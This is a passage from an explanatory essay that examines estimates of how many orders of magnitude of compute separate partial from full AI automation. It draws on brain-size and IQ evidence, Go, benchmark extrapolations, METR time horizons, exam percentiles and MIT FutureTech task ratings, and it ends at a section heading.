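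Given a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, we would expect the brains of people with IQs of 45 and 155 to differ in size by less than 20% on average. Brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ. The tenfold figure is how much larger a brain would have to be to produce that IQ difference if size were the only thing that changed. This is a sensible quantity to estimate, since effective compute also expresses better algorithms as an equivalent amount of extra computing. But because real brains differ so much less in size, nearly all of the estimate comes from extrapolating far beyond the data.

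The shape of that line makes an enormous difference, and measurements of people can't settle it. Here are three possible rules, all of which begin with the same 4.5 points for the first 10%. The third is invented for illustration:

| Rule | 21% larger brain | Tenfold larger brain |
|---|---|---|
| Each further 10% adds 4.5 points (Davidson) | 9.0 points | About 110 points |
| Each extra tenth of an average brain adds 4.5 points | 9.5 points | 405 points |
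| Each further 10% adds 5% fewer points than the one before | 8.8 points | About 64 points |

The rules' predictions differ by less than one IQ point for a brain 21% larger than average, which is far too little to detect in noisy data, but by more than 300 points for a brain ten times the average size. If compute grows with the square of brain size, the second rule implies a gap of about 1 OOM, half of Davidson's figure. Under the third rule, a larger brain can add at most 90 points, so no brain size would produce Davidson's 110.

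The rule can fail even for modest differences when the brains differ in other ways. Cox and colleagues point out that men's brains are on average about 1.4 SDs larger than women's, while there is little or no difference in mean intelligence. The correlation of 0.276 would predict a difference of almost 6 IQ points. They mention research suggesting that other properties of the brain may compensate for its overall size. AI models of different sizes can also differ in design. Davidson mentions that developers can adjust an algorithm to suit a larger model, which is a reason why AI might gain more from size than people do.

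### Do larger brains get more to learn from?

Davidson's 2 OOM figure assumes that a larger model gets more training data. The reviewer knew of no evidence that people with larger brains get more of anything comparable, and thought this should halve the estimate to 1 OOM. The human data show the effect of a larger brain with the same experience, so if a tenfold larger brain gains 110 points, it does so with only ten times the compute. A developer with ten times the compute could do the same, or split the extra compute between a larger model and more data if that worked better.

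The objection is sound, but it depends on AI training gaining as much from scale as human learning does. Davidson thought the brain's way of learning might make better use of extra size than current AI training does. Greenblatt also notes that a brain ten times larger does ten times as much computation whenever it thinks. A developer who increases training compute tenfold in the usual way gets a model only about three times as large. Greenblatt therefore lowers the estimate from 6 SDs per OOM to 4 or 5.

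There is some evidence that species with larger brains learn from more experience. The reviewer compared the ages at which young animals reach one stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Cats, with about 250 million neurons in the cortex, reach it at two weeks, while humans, with 16.3 billion, reach it at eight months. Humans therefore have about 65 times as many cortical neurons and take about 17 times as long. This partly supports squaring the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans, although learning time grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

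### Machines don't gain abilities in the human order

The most serious problem with the comparison is that it assumes an AI would pass through the human levels of ability. It treats the 20% mark as the level of a person with a low IQ and the 100% mark as the level of a person with a very high one. Even a perfect measurement of how IQ depends on brain size wouldn't fix this. Davidson gives the calculator as a counterexample. It can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head, but it can't do anything else that such a person can.

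Language models are a less extreme case. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander observes that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which many less able people can't do, and suggests that comparing people's brains may be a bad way to approach the question. An AI can reach the 20% mark by doing only the work that suits it best, but full automation requires it to do the rest as well.

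The reviewer pictures each task as a point on a chart. One direction shows the lowest IQ that a person needs to do the task, and the other shows how hard the task is for machines compared with people. The brain-size estimate covers only the first direction. Suppose that differences in the IQ needed spread tasks evenly over 2 OOMs of training compute. The easiest fifth of the work then takes up the first 0.4 OOMs, which leaves a gap of 1.6. Now suppose that how well tasks suit machines spreads them over another 3 OOMs, independently of IQ. The hardest task is now 5 OOMs above the easiest, AI reaches the 20% mark after about 1.5, and the gap is about 3.5 OOMs. (The 3 OOMs are only for illustration.)

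The same problem affects the comparison with chimpanzees. The reviewer would expect a primate brain that kept growing to overtake people at almost everything at about the same time, because it works much like a human brain. AI works differently, so it will probably become useful in many jobs long before it can do all of them. The reviewer therefore treats the IQ evidence as a lower bound on the gap, and possibly a very loose one. Davidson also thought the IQ evidence left out this difference between machines and people, and raised the best guess from about 1 OOM to 2 or 3.

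An uneven set of abilities could make the gap smaller in one way. People can't outrun cheetahs, but they have found other ways to travel faster. The reviewer allows that an AI far better than people at enough things might likewise find ways around its weaknesses and do the remaining work without first becoming good at each part of it in the way people are.

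## Does crossing the human range in one skill tell us about all tasks?

The main objection to estimating the gap from Go, or any other single skill, comes from *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the unsigned review that also criticises the brain-size estimates. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid work is for AI than the easiest, while the compute needed to take a Go program from amateur to champion measures only the range of human ability at Go. These two quantities can't be the same, because when the review was written, AI had already passed the best humans in many skills while it was still worse than the weakest humans in others.

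The reviewer thinks the range of human ability within one skill can mislead forecasters in either direction. It can be too wide, because only the very best Go players make a living from the game, and much of the gap between them and weaker players comes from practice and motivation. It can also be too narrow, because it leaves out how much harder some tasks are for machines than others. The reviewer wants anyone who cites the distance from 20 kyu to 9 dan to explain what it has to do with automating the economy, and doubts there is a good explanation.

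Davidson had already conceded part of this in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which acknowledges that crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in every economically valuable task. Evidence from a single domain therefore underestimates the gap, especially evidence from Go, "which is just one game". This is less of a problem for language models, because language makes up a large part of all cognitive work.

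### An economy with five tasks

An invented economy shows how far apart the two quantities can be. It has five tasks, and each accounts for a fifth of all pay. AI reaches partial automation when it can do the first task and full automation when it can do all five. The table gives the training compute AI needs to work at a beginner's level and to match the best human at each task, as powers of ten (24 means 10²⁴ FLOP). Suppose for now that employers pay only for the best work, much as in Go.

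| Task | Staggered economy: beginner | Staggered economy: best human | Bunched economy: beginner | Bunched economy: best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 24 | 25 | 24 | 30 |
| Translation | 26 | 27 | 24.25 | 30.25 |
| Driving | 28 | 29 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Teaching | 30 | 31 | 24.75 | 30.75 |
| Research | 32 | 33 | 25 | 31 |

In the staggered economy, AI crosses the human range in any one task with 1 OOM of extra compute, but it masters the tasks one after another, so the gap from partial to full automation is 8 OOMs (from 25 to 33). In the bunched economy, crossing the range in any one task takes 6 OOMs, but AI masters all five tasks at nearly the same time, so the gap is only 1 OOM (from 30 to 31). A forecaster who studied only bookkeeping would guess 1 OOM for the staggered economy, which is too low, and 6 OOMs for the bunched economy, which is too high.

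The gap in the bunched economy is small only if we assume that employers pay for nothing but the best work. In most jobs, they pay less skilled people too. Suppose instead that pay is spread evenly along the human range, so that an AI a sixth of the way up can do a sixth of the paid work in that task. In the bunched economy, AI then reaches the 20% mark at 10^25.7 FLOP and the gap is 5.3 OOMs, close to the 6 OOMs it takes to cross the range in each task. In the staggered economy, the gap is still 8 OOMs.

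The compute needed for any piece of work has two parts:

**OOMs for a piece of work = OOMs to reach the bottom of the human range in that task + OOMs from there to the level the work requires**

Game records and training curves are evidence of how much more compute AI needs to go from beginner to expert level in one skill. The gap between partial and full automation depends on how much the total compute needed for a task varies across all paid work. The range within one skill is therefore a good estimate of the gap only if AI reaches beginner level in every task at about the same compute, the ranges are about equally wide, and people at every level within them do paid work.

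Go doesn't meet the last of these conditions, because hardly anyone below professional level earns money from it. It also seems doubtful that the human range is equally wide in every task, since AI took three years to cross it on ImageNet and about 49 in chess. The condition about a common starting point matters most, and testing it requires comparing AI's performance on different tasks.

### Comparing different tasks

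Davidson's most direct evidence of this kind came from Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had tested eight language models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, on many benchmarks (standard tests). Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero and the maximum as 100%, then plotted them against how well each model predicted the next word of a text. Researchers already had formulas relating prediction quality to compute, so he could extend the trends to forecast the compute needed for any score.

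Finnveden extended the trends using both straight lines and S-shaped curves. Straight lines probably reach the highest scores too soon, because progress tends to slow near the maximum. S-shaped curves allow for this slowdown but may bend too early. The first category passes 90% about 4 orders of magnitude before the last one with straight lines, and about 5 with S-shaped curves.

The *Takeoff speeds report* then adjusts these figures. Both figures include text completion, which is almost exactly what developers train language models to do, and leaving it out brings the estimate to about 4 OOMs. Researchers had since found a better way to divide compute between model size and data, which lowers the estimate to about 3. Davidson then added a guess of 2 OOMs because jobs differ from each other much more than language tests do, bringing the total to 5.

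It seems right to add something to the gap estimated from a single skill. Finnveden found the models' progress surprisingly similar across categories, but noted that researchers had chosen tests of suitable difficulty for the models of the time. Researchers learn little from a test that every model passes or every model fails, so benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than real work.

But selection can also make the spread too wide. Many benchmark designers throw out questions that a language model already answers correctly. For the ANLI benchmark, designers paid people to write questions that fooled a model, trained a new model on those questions, and repeated the process. Finnveden left ANLI out of his extrapolations because GPT-3 had barely started to improve on it. He warned that if designers keep filtering in this way, the remaining questions may be ones that AI is unusually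 bad at but that rarely come up in practice. The last benchmark to reach 90% could then be harder for AI than any paid work.

On arithmetic and unscrambling words, unlike the other tasks, the smaller models made no progress, and then scores rose very quickly. Finnveden attributes this to the tasks being narrow, so that a model gets them right fairly consistently once it starts to learn the trick. They resemble the tasks in the staggered economy, where AI arrives late and crosses the range quickly.

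More recent evidence comes from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends this measurement from software and research to other work, such as driving and operating a computer. It found similar trends across domains, but different task lengths. When AI operated a computer by looking at the screen, the tasks it could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, according to METR (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that these lengths vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

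These are orders of magnitude of working time, so they need converting to effective compute. In the original software tests, the length of task that AI could complete doubled every seven months, or possibly every four months in 2024. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, which puts computer use about two to four years behind software. At 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, that is a lag of roughly 2 to 5 OOMs. The conversion assumes that both abilities improve at the same rate and that compute drives the improvement, but it suggests that two kinds of office work can be as far apart as the first and last of Finnveden's categories.

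### Games, language and long tasks

Davidson also compared two AI systems of similar size. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, an early language model, had 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 4 OOMs less. AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets a reward when they work. It got much less information from each game than a language model gets from a page of text, because a language model gets feedback on every word it predicts. If some jobs need reinforcement learning and others only need training on text prediction, that difference alone could make the gap more than 4 OOMs.

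A serious weakness of the comparison is that it matches the two systems in size but not in skill. AlphaStar was better than nearly all human players, while GPT-1 was nowhere near as good as a competent writer. A language model that wrote as well as AlphaStar played would have needed far more than 10¹⁹ FLOP. Much of the 4-OOM gap may therefore reflect this difference in skill. Developers also now combine the two methods by training a language model on text first and applying reinforcement learning afterwards, so the model doesn't have to learn everything from rewards.

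The reviewer took the figure more seriously and pointed out that it could add to others. If tasks that need reinforcement learning vary in difficulty by 4 OOMs, as language tasks do, and all of them require an extra 4 OOMs, then 8 OOMs separate the easiest language task from the hardest reinforcement-learning task. That gap matters only if both tasks are part of paid work.

A related argument is that training takes more compute when feedback takes longer to arrive. A model predicting the next word gets feedback at once, but if it manages a project, nobody may know for months whether its decisions were good. The horizon length of a task is the average amount of data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. If training needs a fixed number of these judgements, compute grows in proportion to the horizon length. A year contains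 about 30 million seconds, so going from one-second tasks to one-year tasks with a model of the same size would take 7.5 OOMs more compute.

Davidson expected developers to find ways to train for long tasks with less compute, and expected the first 20% of work to need horizons longer than one second. Going from ten seconds to a month gives about 5 orders of magnitude. He gave this argument little weight because it isn't clear that horizon length is a useful concept, and Finnveden was also unsure whether the concept was coherent.

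The last comparison covers a broad set of abilities within one domain. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson allowed another factor of 3 for better algorithms, which makes 2.5 OOMs. Judging from the difference between the two models, Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs, would take AI from performing a fifth of language tasks to performing all of them. Allowing for better training methods reduced this estimate to 4 OOMs.

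That estimate is hard to check because it depends on one person's impression of two models that were both far below human level at most work. Davidson worried that people may be worse at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. If so, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger than it felt, and fewer such steps may be enough.

### When AI can do only part of a job

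All of these comparisons suggest a gap of several OOMs. Davidson also gave an argument for a much smaller gap. Giving a presentation, for example, involves finding articles, picking out the useful information, planning, writing, checking for errors and speaking. An AI that can write the slides from a plan in a particular format may save no time if somebody has to prepare the plan in that format. Employers may therefore get little from AI until it can do nearly all of a job. Many jobs also consist of similar small tasks, so AI could reach that point in most of them at about the same time.

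The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with an economy of 100 small tasks. Each job needs 90 of them, and AI is no help in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. AI learns the small tasks one at a time in random order. Suppose they are spread evenly over 8 OOMs of training compute (a figure chosen only for illustration). If we count the small tasks themselves, AI reaches the 20% mark after learning 20 of them, and the gap is more than 6 OOMs. If we count only work that employers can hand over to AI, it reaches that mark after about 88 small tasks, and the gap is about 1 OOM.

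The gap shrinks in this example because partial automation comes later, while full automation takes as much compute as before. AI can do more than 80 of the 100 small tasks before the takeoff, by Davidson's definition, begins. A small gap of this kind would follow a long period in which AI was very capable but awkward to use, which is different from a sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument is sensitive to the threshold of 80. If AI were useful in a job as soon as it could do 45 of the 90 small tasks, it would reach the 20% mark at around the 50th small task, and the gap would be about 4 OOMs. Davidson cites a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that most occupations include some tasks that machine learning can do, that few consist entirely of them, and that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. The need for redesign supports the argument, but the mix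 of automatable and non-automatable tasks within jobs is what we'd expect if tasks vary a lot in difficulty.

The reviewer questioned whether forecasters should represent these difficulties as a smaller gap. A delay in reorganising work and a small difference in compute both shorten the measured takeoff, but the events during it can be very different. The reviewer would rather model the delays separately.

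### How the estimates became 4 OOMs

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | What Davidson took from it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets a maximum | 5 |
| What existing AI can't do | Raises the starting point, which lowers the maximum | 3 |
| Comparisons between domains (benchmarks, AlphaStar and GPT-1) | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
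| Progress within one domain (GPT-2 to GPT-3, Go) | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size in animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size in people | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | A smaller gap, with no figure | 4 |
| **Overall** | **About 4 OOMs, 1 to 8 plausible** | |

Davidson says that a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table was one influence on the final figure. A simple version comes out close to it. Five of the rows have a best guess or a minimum that can stand in for one. Using 5 OOMs for horizon length and 2.5 for human brains, the average is:

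**(4 × 5 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2.5) / 14 ≈ 4.2 OOMs**

The Go figure hardly affects the average. Davidson's figure was about 1 OOM for Go and about 4 for GPT-2 to GPT-3, but the best guess for the row that combines them is 5, because Davidson was correcting for everything that progress in one domain leaves out. Removing the row lowers the average from 4.2 to 4.0. Even if the row contained only the uncorrected Go figure, the average would still be 3.3. The KataGo and Hex results suggest that the Go figure should be about twice as high, but changing it from 1 OOM to 2 in that uncorrected row would raise the average by only 0.2.

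The result depends much more on the last row, which has a weight of 4 but no figure. Counting it as 1 OOM would lower the average to about 3.5.

The maximum in the first row is the distance from the largest training run at the time to full automation. The gap must be smaller than that because existing AI could not yet do even 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson put the largest run at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP, which are 11.5 OOMs apart. The full report rounds this to 12, but Davidson's published summary gives "<7.5 OOMs" next to the same two numbers.

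The 7.5 must be a mistake. The summary then tightens the maximum to 9 OOMs, on the grounds that even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would not be enough for partial automation, and 9 is not tighter than 7.5. A maximum of 7.5 would be correct for a starting point of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so two calculations may have got mixed up. The full report reaches that starting point by assuming that the commercial value of AI doubles with each OOM of training compute. Going from 1% of cognitive tasks to 20% takes a little over four doublings, or a little over 4 OOMs. The mistake doesn't affect the overall estimate, because the summary's table uses 9.

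The maximum matters more if full automation is easier than Davidson expected. The best guess for the gap falls to 2 or 3 OOMs if full automation takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, because that leaves little room above existing AI, and rises to 5 or 6 OOMs if it takes 10³⁸ FLOP or more.

### Should forecasters average lower bounds?

The reviewer also objected to the averaging, regarding both the benchmark comparisons and the brain-size estimates as lower bounds, and thought Davidson should use roughly the largest of them. If one kind of evidence shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then the gap is at least 5, and the average of 3.5 contradicts the second finding.

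This is correct for bounds that are certain, but Davidson's are rough estimates that could be wrong in either direction. Suppose five estimates of the same lower bound each have a random error with an SD of 1 OOM. The largest of the five will be too high by more than 1 OOM on average, because it tends to be the one with the largest upward error.

The bounds also measure something slightly different from Davidson's gap, so a lower bound on how much tasks vary in difficulty is not always a lower bound on the gap. The reviewer defined the gap as the distance from the easiest task to the hardest, and Finnveden's 4 to 5 OOMs is the distance from the first category to the last. Davidson's gap starts when AI can do 20% of the work. If tasks are spread evenly over 5 OOMs, the first OOM falls before that point and the gap is only 4 OOMs. The difficulty of automating part of a job could move the starting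 point even higher.

Davidson's best guesses in the table already include corrections to the raw bounds, among them the one that raised the human brain estimate. But the corrections seem inconsistent. The corrected comparisons between AI systems point to 5 OOMs and the corrected brain comparisons point to 2 or 3, although all of them are supposed to estimate the same gap. Nothing in the brain comparisons shows how large their correction should be.

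Davidson also thought that a gap much above 5 OOMs was in tension with how IQ varies with brain size. That tension disappears if the brain evidence only provides a lower bound. Dropping both brain rows raises the average from 4.2 to 5 OOMs. The higher figure seems a better summary of how much tasks differ in difficulty for AI, though the problem of automating part of a job could still lower the gap to 4 OOMs or less. At 1.2 OOMs a year, each extra OOM would add about ten months to the takeoff.

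### Does AI have a general ability?

Progress in one task would be better evidence of progress in all tasks if a single ability lay behind them all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against the idea of such an ability. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To rank all minds on a single scale, someone would have to list the kinds of goals and environments, weight each one, and combine the results into a score. Another list with different weights would be just as reasonable and could produce a very different ranking.

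They call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. An image classifier may be reliable on almost every photograph and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. That mistake would be alarming in a person, but it doesn't show that a machine that works differently is generally incompetent, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people are. Nor does good performance on one kind of task show that a machine is generally competent. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but the evidence linking those scores to other abilities comes from studying people. Similarly, AlphaGo beat the best Go players but couldn't read or plan a journey.

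This criticism is less of a problem for Davidson's gap than for Yudkowsky's line from village idiot to Einstein, because the gap requires only a list of tasks and the compute each one needs, not a scale of intelligence. But the tasks still have to be weighted, and weighting them by 2020 pay is the kind of choice Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind. The reviewer suggested repeating the analysis with pay from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice matters.

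The best reply is that AI models seem to have something like a general factor. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one factor similarly accounts for about half of the variation in AI models' scores across a large set of benchmarks. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the typical correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

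Other studies found an even stronger general factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), it accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer also cites a figure of 66% for 591 models, from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). But the factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's figure fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The two groups contained only eight and four models, so the fall could be due to chance.

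A general factor in AI models also has more mundane explanations. Krakauer points out that early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which is enough to produce high correlations. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the general factor in people to their brains having roughly the same architecture. Most language models also share an architecture and learn from similar text. Their scores may therefore be good evidence about other language models without being evidence about whether the same things are difficult for AI and people.

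Even a perfect correlation between abilities would not guarantee a small gap, because correlation doesn't measure how far apart the abilities are. Suppose every model scores exactly 30 points lower on one test than on another, and each OOM of compute adds 10 points to both scores. The correlation is 1, but AI needs 3 more OOMs of compute to reach any given score on the harder test.

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both. A second, weaker factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out, is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. The Claude models in the data were good at using computers and carrying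 out long tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits the company's focus on programming. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries also suggests that improving one skill doesn't improve all the others.

In the contingent world, getting from partial to full automation requires collecting data and building practice environments for each remaining kind of work. Davidson's model has no separate input for data or environments, so it could underestimate how long the transition takes even if 4 orders of magnitude is the right figure for compute.

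## How quickly have language models crossed the human range?

Language models can sit the same exams as people, so their progress through the human range is easier to measure than that of a 1950s chess program. In the Redwood Research post that also covers brain size, Greenblatt estimates that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute has raised their performance by about one standard deviation (SD) of human ability. At 1.2 OOMs a year, models would take five years to climb six SDs, roughly the distance from the average person to the best in the world. Models have progressed at least that fast in mathematics, but their progress in ordinary paid work is harder to judge because a model that does well in an exam may still produce work that no employer would accept.

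### From exam percentiles to standard deviations

A percentile is the share of test-takers who scored lower. Equal steps in percentiles are not equal steps in ability, because most people are close to the average. In a normal distribution, moving up one SD takes someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but the same improvement takes someone at the 97.7th only to the 99.9th. Greenblatt therefore converts each model's percentile into SDs above or below the average and takes the difference:

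**gain = newer model's position in SDs − older model's position in SDs**

On the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools, OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about the 40th percentile and a text-only version of GPT-4 at about the 83rd. The 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below the average and the 83rd is 0.95 SDs above it, so the gain is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt used the text-only version because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images either. The other exams gave these results:

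| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics (college entrance) | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate school entrance) | 1.0 SDs |
| LSAT | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP calculus (advanced high-school course) | 1.9 SDs |

The average gain is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times (1 to 1.5 OOMs) as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain is about 1 SD per OOM. This estimate is very rough. Dividing the smallest gain by the larger compute figure gives 0.3 SDs per OOM, and dividing the largest gain by the smaller figure gives 1.9.

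Some of the variation comes from the exams themselves. AP exams have only five grades, so each grade covers a wide band of percentiles, and a model's exact position within that band is unknown. On the verbal GRE, GPT-4 scored so close to the maximum that its score may understate its improvement.

Greenblatt found a similar rate in contests. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 SD better than the one before, both on Codeforces, a programming competition site, and on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large.

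But those OOMs refer only to the reinforcement-learning stage. If that stage was a small part of training at first, total training compute grew by much less than a factor of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that it took 1% of o1-preview's compute. Increasing it a hundredfold would only double the total, so the models would have gained 2 SDs for 0.3 OOMs of total compute. Developers can get such a large gain from so little extra compute only once, because after reinforcement learning has become the largest part of training, another tenfold increase in it adds nearly a full OOM to the total.

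Contest results may also overstate the models' progress on other tasks. Programming and mathematics problems are the easiest to train on with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so a model that gains 1 SD on them may gain much less at writing or managing people.

### What one SD per OOM means within a profession

Greenblatt imagines a profession with two million members, where the median member ranks one millionth. Someone 2 SDs above the median ranks about 50,000th, someone 3 SDs above ranks about 2,700th, and someone 4 SDs above ranks 63rd. Someone 5 SDs above would be slightly better than the best member. An AI that improves by 1 SD per OOM therefore needs about 5 OOMs to get from the median to the top, which takes a little over four years at 1.2 OOMs a year.

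Greenblatt also considers a rule in which each OOM divides an AI's rank by 20. The two rules differ most near the top. Going from 63rd to first takes about 1.4 OOMs under the rank rule, but only about 0.7 if each OOM adds 1.2 SDs, which is Greenblatt's more exact guess. The results from o1-preview to o3 fit a constant gain in SDs better, but Greenblatt suspects that the rank rule is more accurate around the level of the best humans, because AI has historically taken a long time to get through that part of the range.

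### Why brain size suggests a faster crossing

The brain-size comparison gives a much higher rate. If training compute grows with the square of brain size, six SDs of IQ span about 2 OOMs, or 3 SDs per OOM. AI would then cross the human range in 20 months rather than five years.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the whole correlation between brain size and IQ as an effect of size. Using the weaker correlation found within families lowers the brain-based rate from 3 SDs per OOM to about 2.3. IQ and exam results also measure different things. Because they are imperfectly correlated, people who are 1 SD higher in IQ average less than 1 SD higher on any particular exam. If the correlation were 0.8, for example, the rate would fall further, to about 1.8 SDs per OOM, which is within the range of the exam results.

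The choice of test-takers has the opposite effect. Most people who take the LSAT have finished college, so their ability varies less than that of the general population. GPT-4's gain on that exam would therefore be less than 1.2 SDs on a general-population scale.

The remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference between brains and current AI. The brain comparison raises Greenblatt's overall guess a little, and Greenblatt expects AI to gain more from each OOM as it moves well beyond human level. For estimating how quickly AI crosses the human range, the evidence from language models seems more relevant because it doesn't require extrapolating from people to machines.

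### Mathematics from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, language models went from struggling with schoolwork to solving a problem that had defeated every human mathematician in about five years.

| Level reached | System | Date | Years until the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 55% of a set of grade-school word problems | OpenAI's version of GPT-3 | October 2021 | About 5 |
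| Solves 92% of the same set | GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 3½ |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | One model each from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | July 2025 | About 1⅓ |
| Proves the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with a mathematician | November 2026 | – |

The Olympiad is the leading contest for high-school students, and both models solved five of its six problems. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, but says Claude was far ahead by the end.

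As with Go, the time language models took to cross the human range depends on the starting point. They took five years from the level of a schoolchild, but only sixteen months from the level of the best teenage contestants. Both periods are far shorter than the decades AI needed in chess and Go, although developers also spent far more on language models than on early game programs.

These dates allow a rough check on Greenblatt's rate. An average adult can solve most grade-school problems, so language models probably passed that level between late 2021 and early 2023. The best mathematician among eight billion people would be a little over 6 SDs above the average. Covering that distance in 3½ to 5 years, at 1.2 OOMs a year, gives about 1 to 1.5 SDs per OOM, close to the estimate from exams and contests. The check is rough because mathematicians owe much of their lead to training, and because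 one proof doesn't make an AI the best at every part of mathematics.

Mathematics, like Go, is a favourable case because a computer can check the answers. A single model can be at different levels even in closely related skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 points on Epoch AI's index for mathematics and 164 on the one for software engineering. That six-point difference is larger than the four-point difference between the model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the overall index.

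### How often models produce usable work

The broadest test of paid work comes from FutureTech, a research group at MIT. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks in which a language model might save at least 10% of the worker's time, and collected data on 6,648 of them.

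For each task they wrote one or two concrete examples, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Five models, from a pool of 41, answered each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A rating of 7 or more means that the manager could use the answer without any edits. The researchers collected more than 60,000 ratings and extended the trend among the leading models to 2030:

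| Quality without edits | Average success, all models | Forecast for leading models by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

The results vary surprisingly little between kinds of work. For the parts of jobs that a language model could help with, success rates at the lowest standard ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair.

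Longer tasks were only a little harder. When a task took people ten times as long, a success rate of 60% fell to about 53%. In METR's tests of software and research tasks, the same increase in length would cut it to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave, in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length. They call their own flatter pattern a rising tide, because AI improves gradually at short and long tasks alike. They found that neither METR's very short tasks nor errors in people's time estimates were likely to be enough to explain the difference. They think the more important reason may be that software tasks have definite right answers, unlike much office work.

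The design may also have made long tasks look easier than they are. The researchers told the models to answer in no more than 700 words. In computing and mathematical jobs, the tasks took people 20 hours on average, and it's hard to believe that 700 words often contain 20 hours of work. Mertens and colleagues think the limit, if anything, hurt the models on long tasks. But it may have led evaluators to judge a plan or summary instead of the work itself.

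Even for tasks that suit language models, getting from fairly good to reliable could take as much compute as Davidson's whole gap. The leading models' success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025, so the odds of success rose from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, success will reach 90% after almost four more years and 95% after about six. At 1.2 OOMs of compute a year, that is between 4 and 5 OOMs for 90% and about 7 for 95%.

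We don't know what success rate AI needs to match human professionals, because the evaluators rated only answers from AI. If managers would reject one human answer in ten, AI could match people at 90%.

### Tests of whole projects

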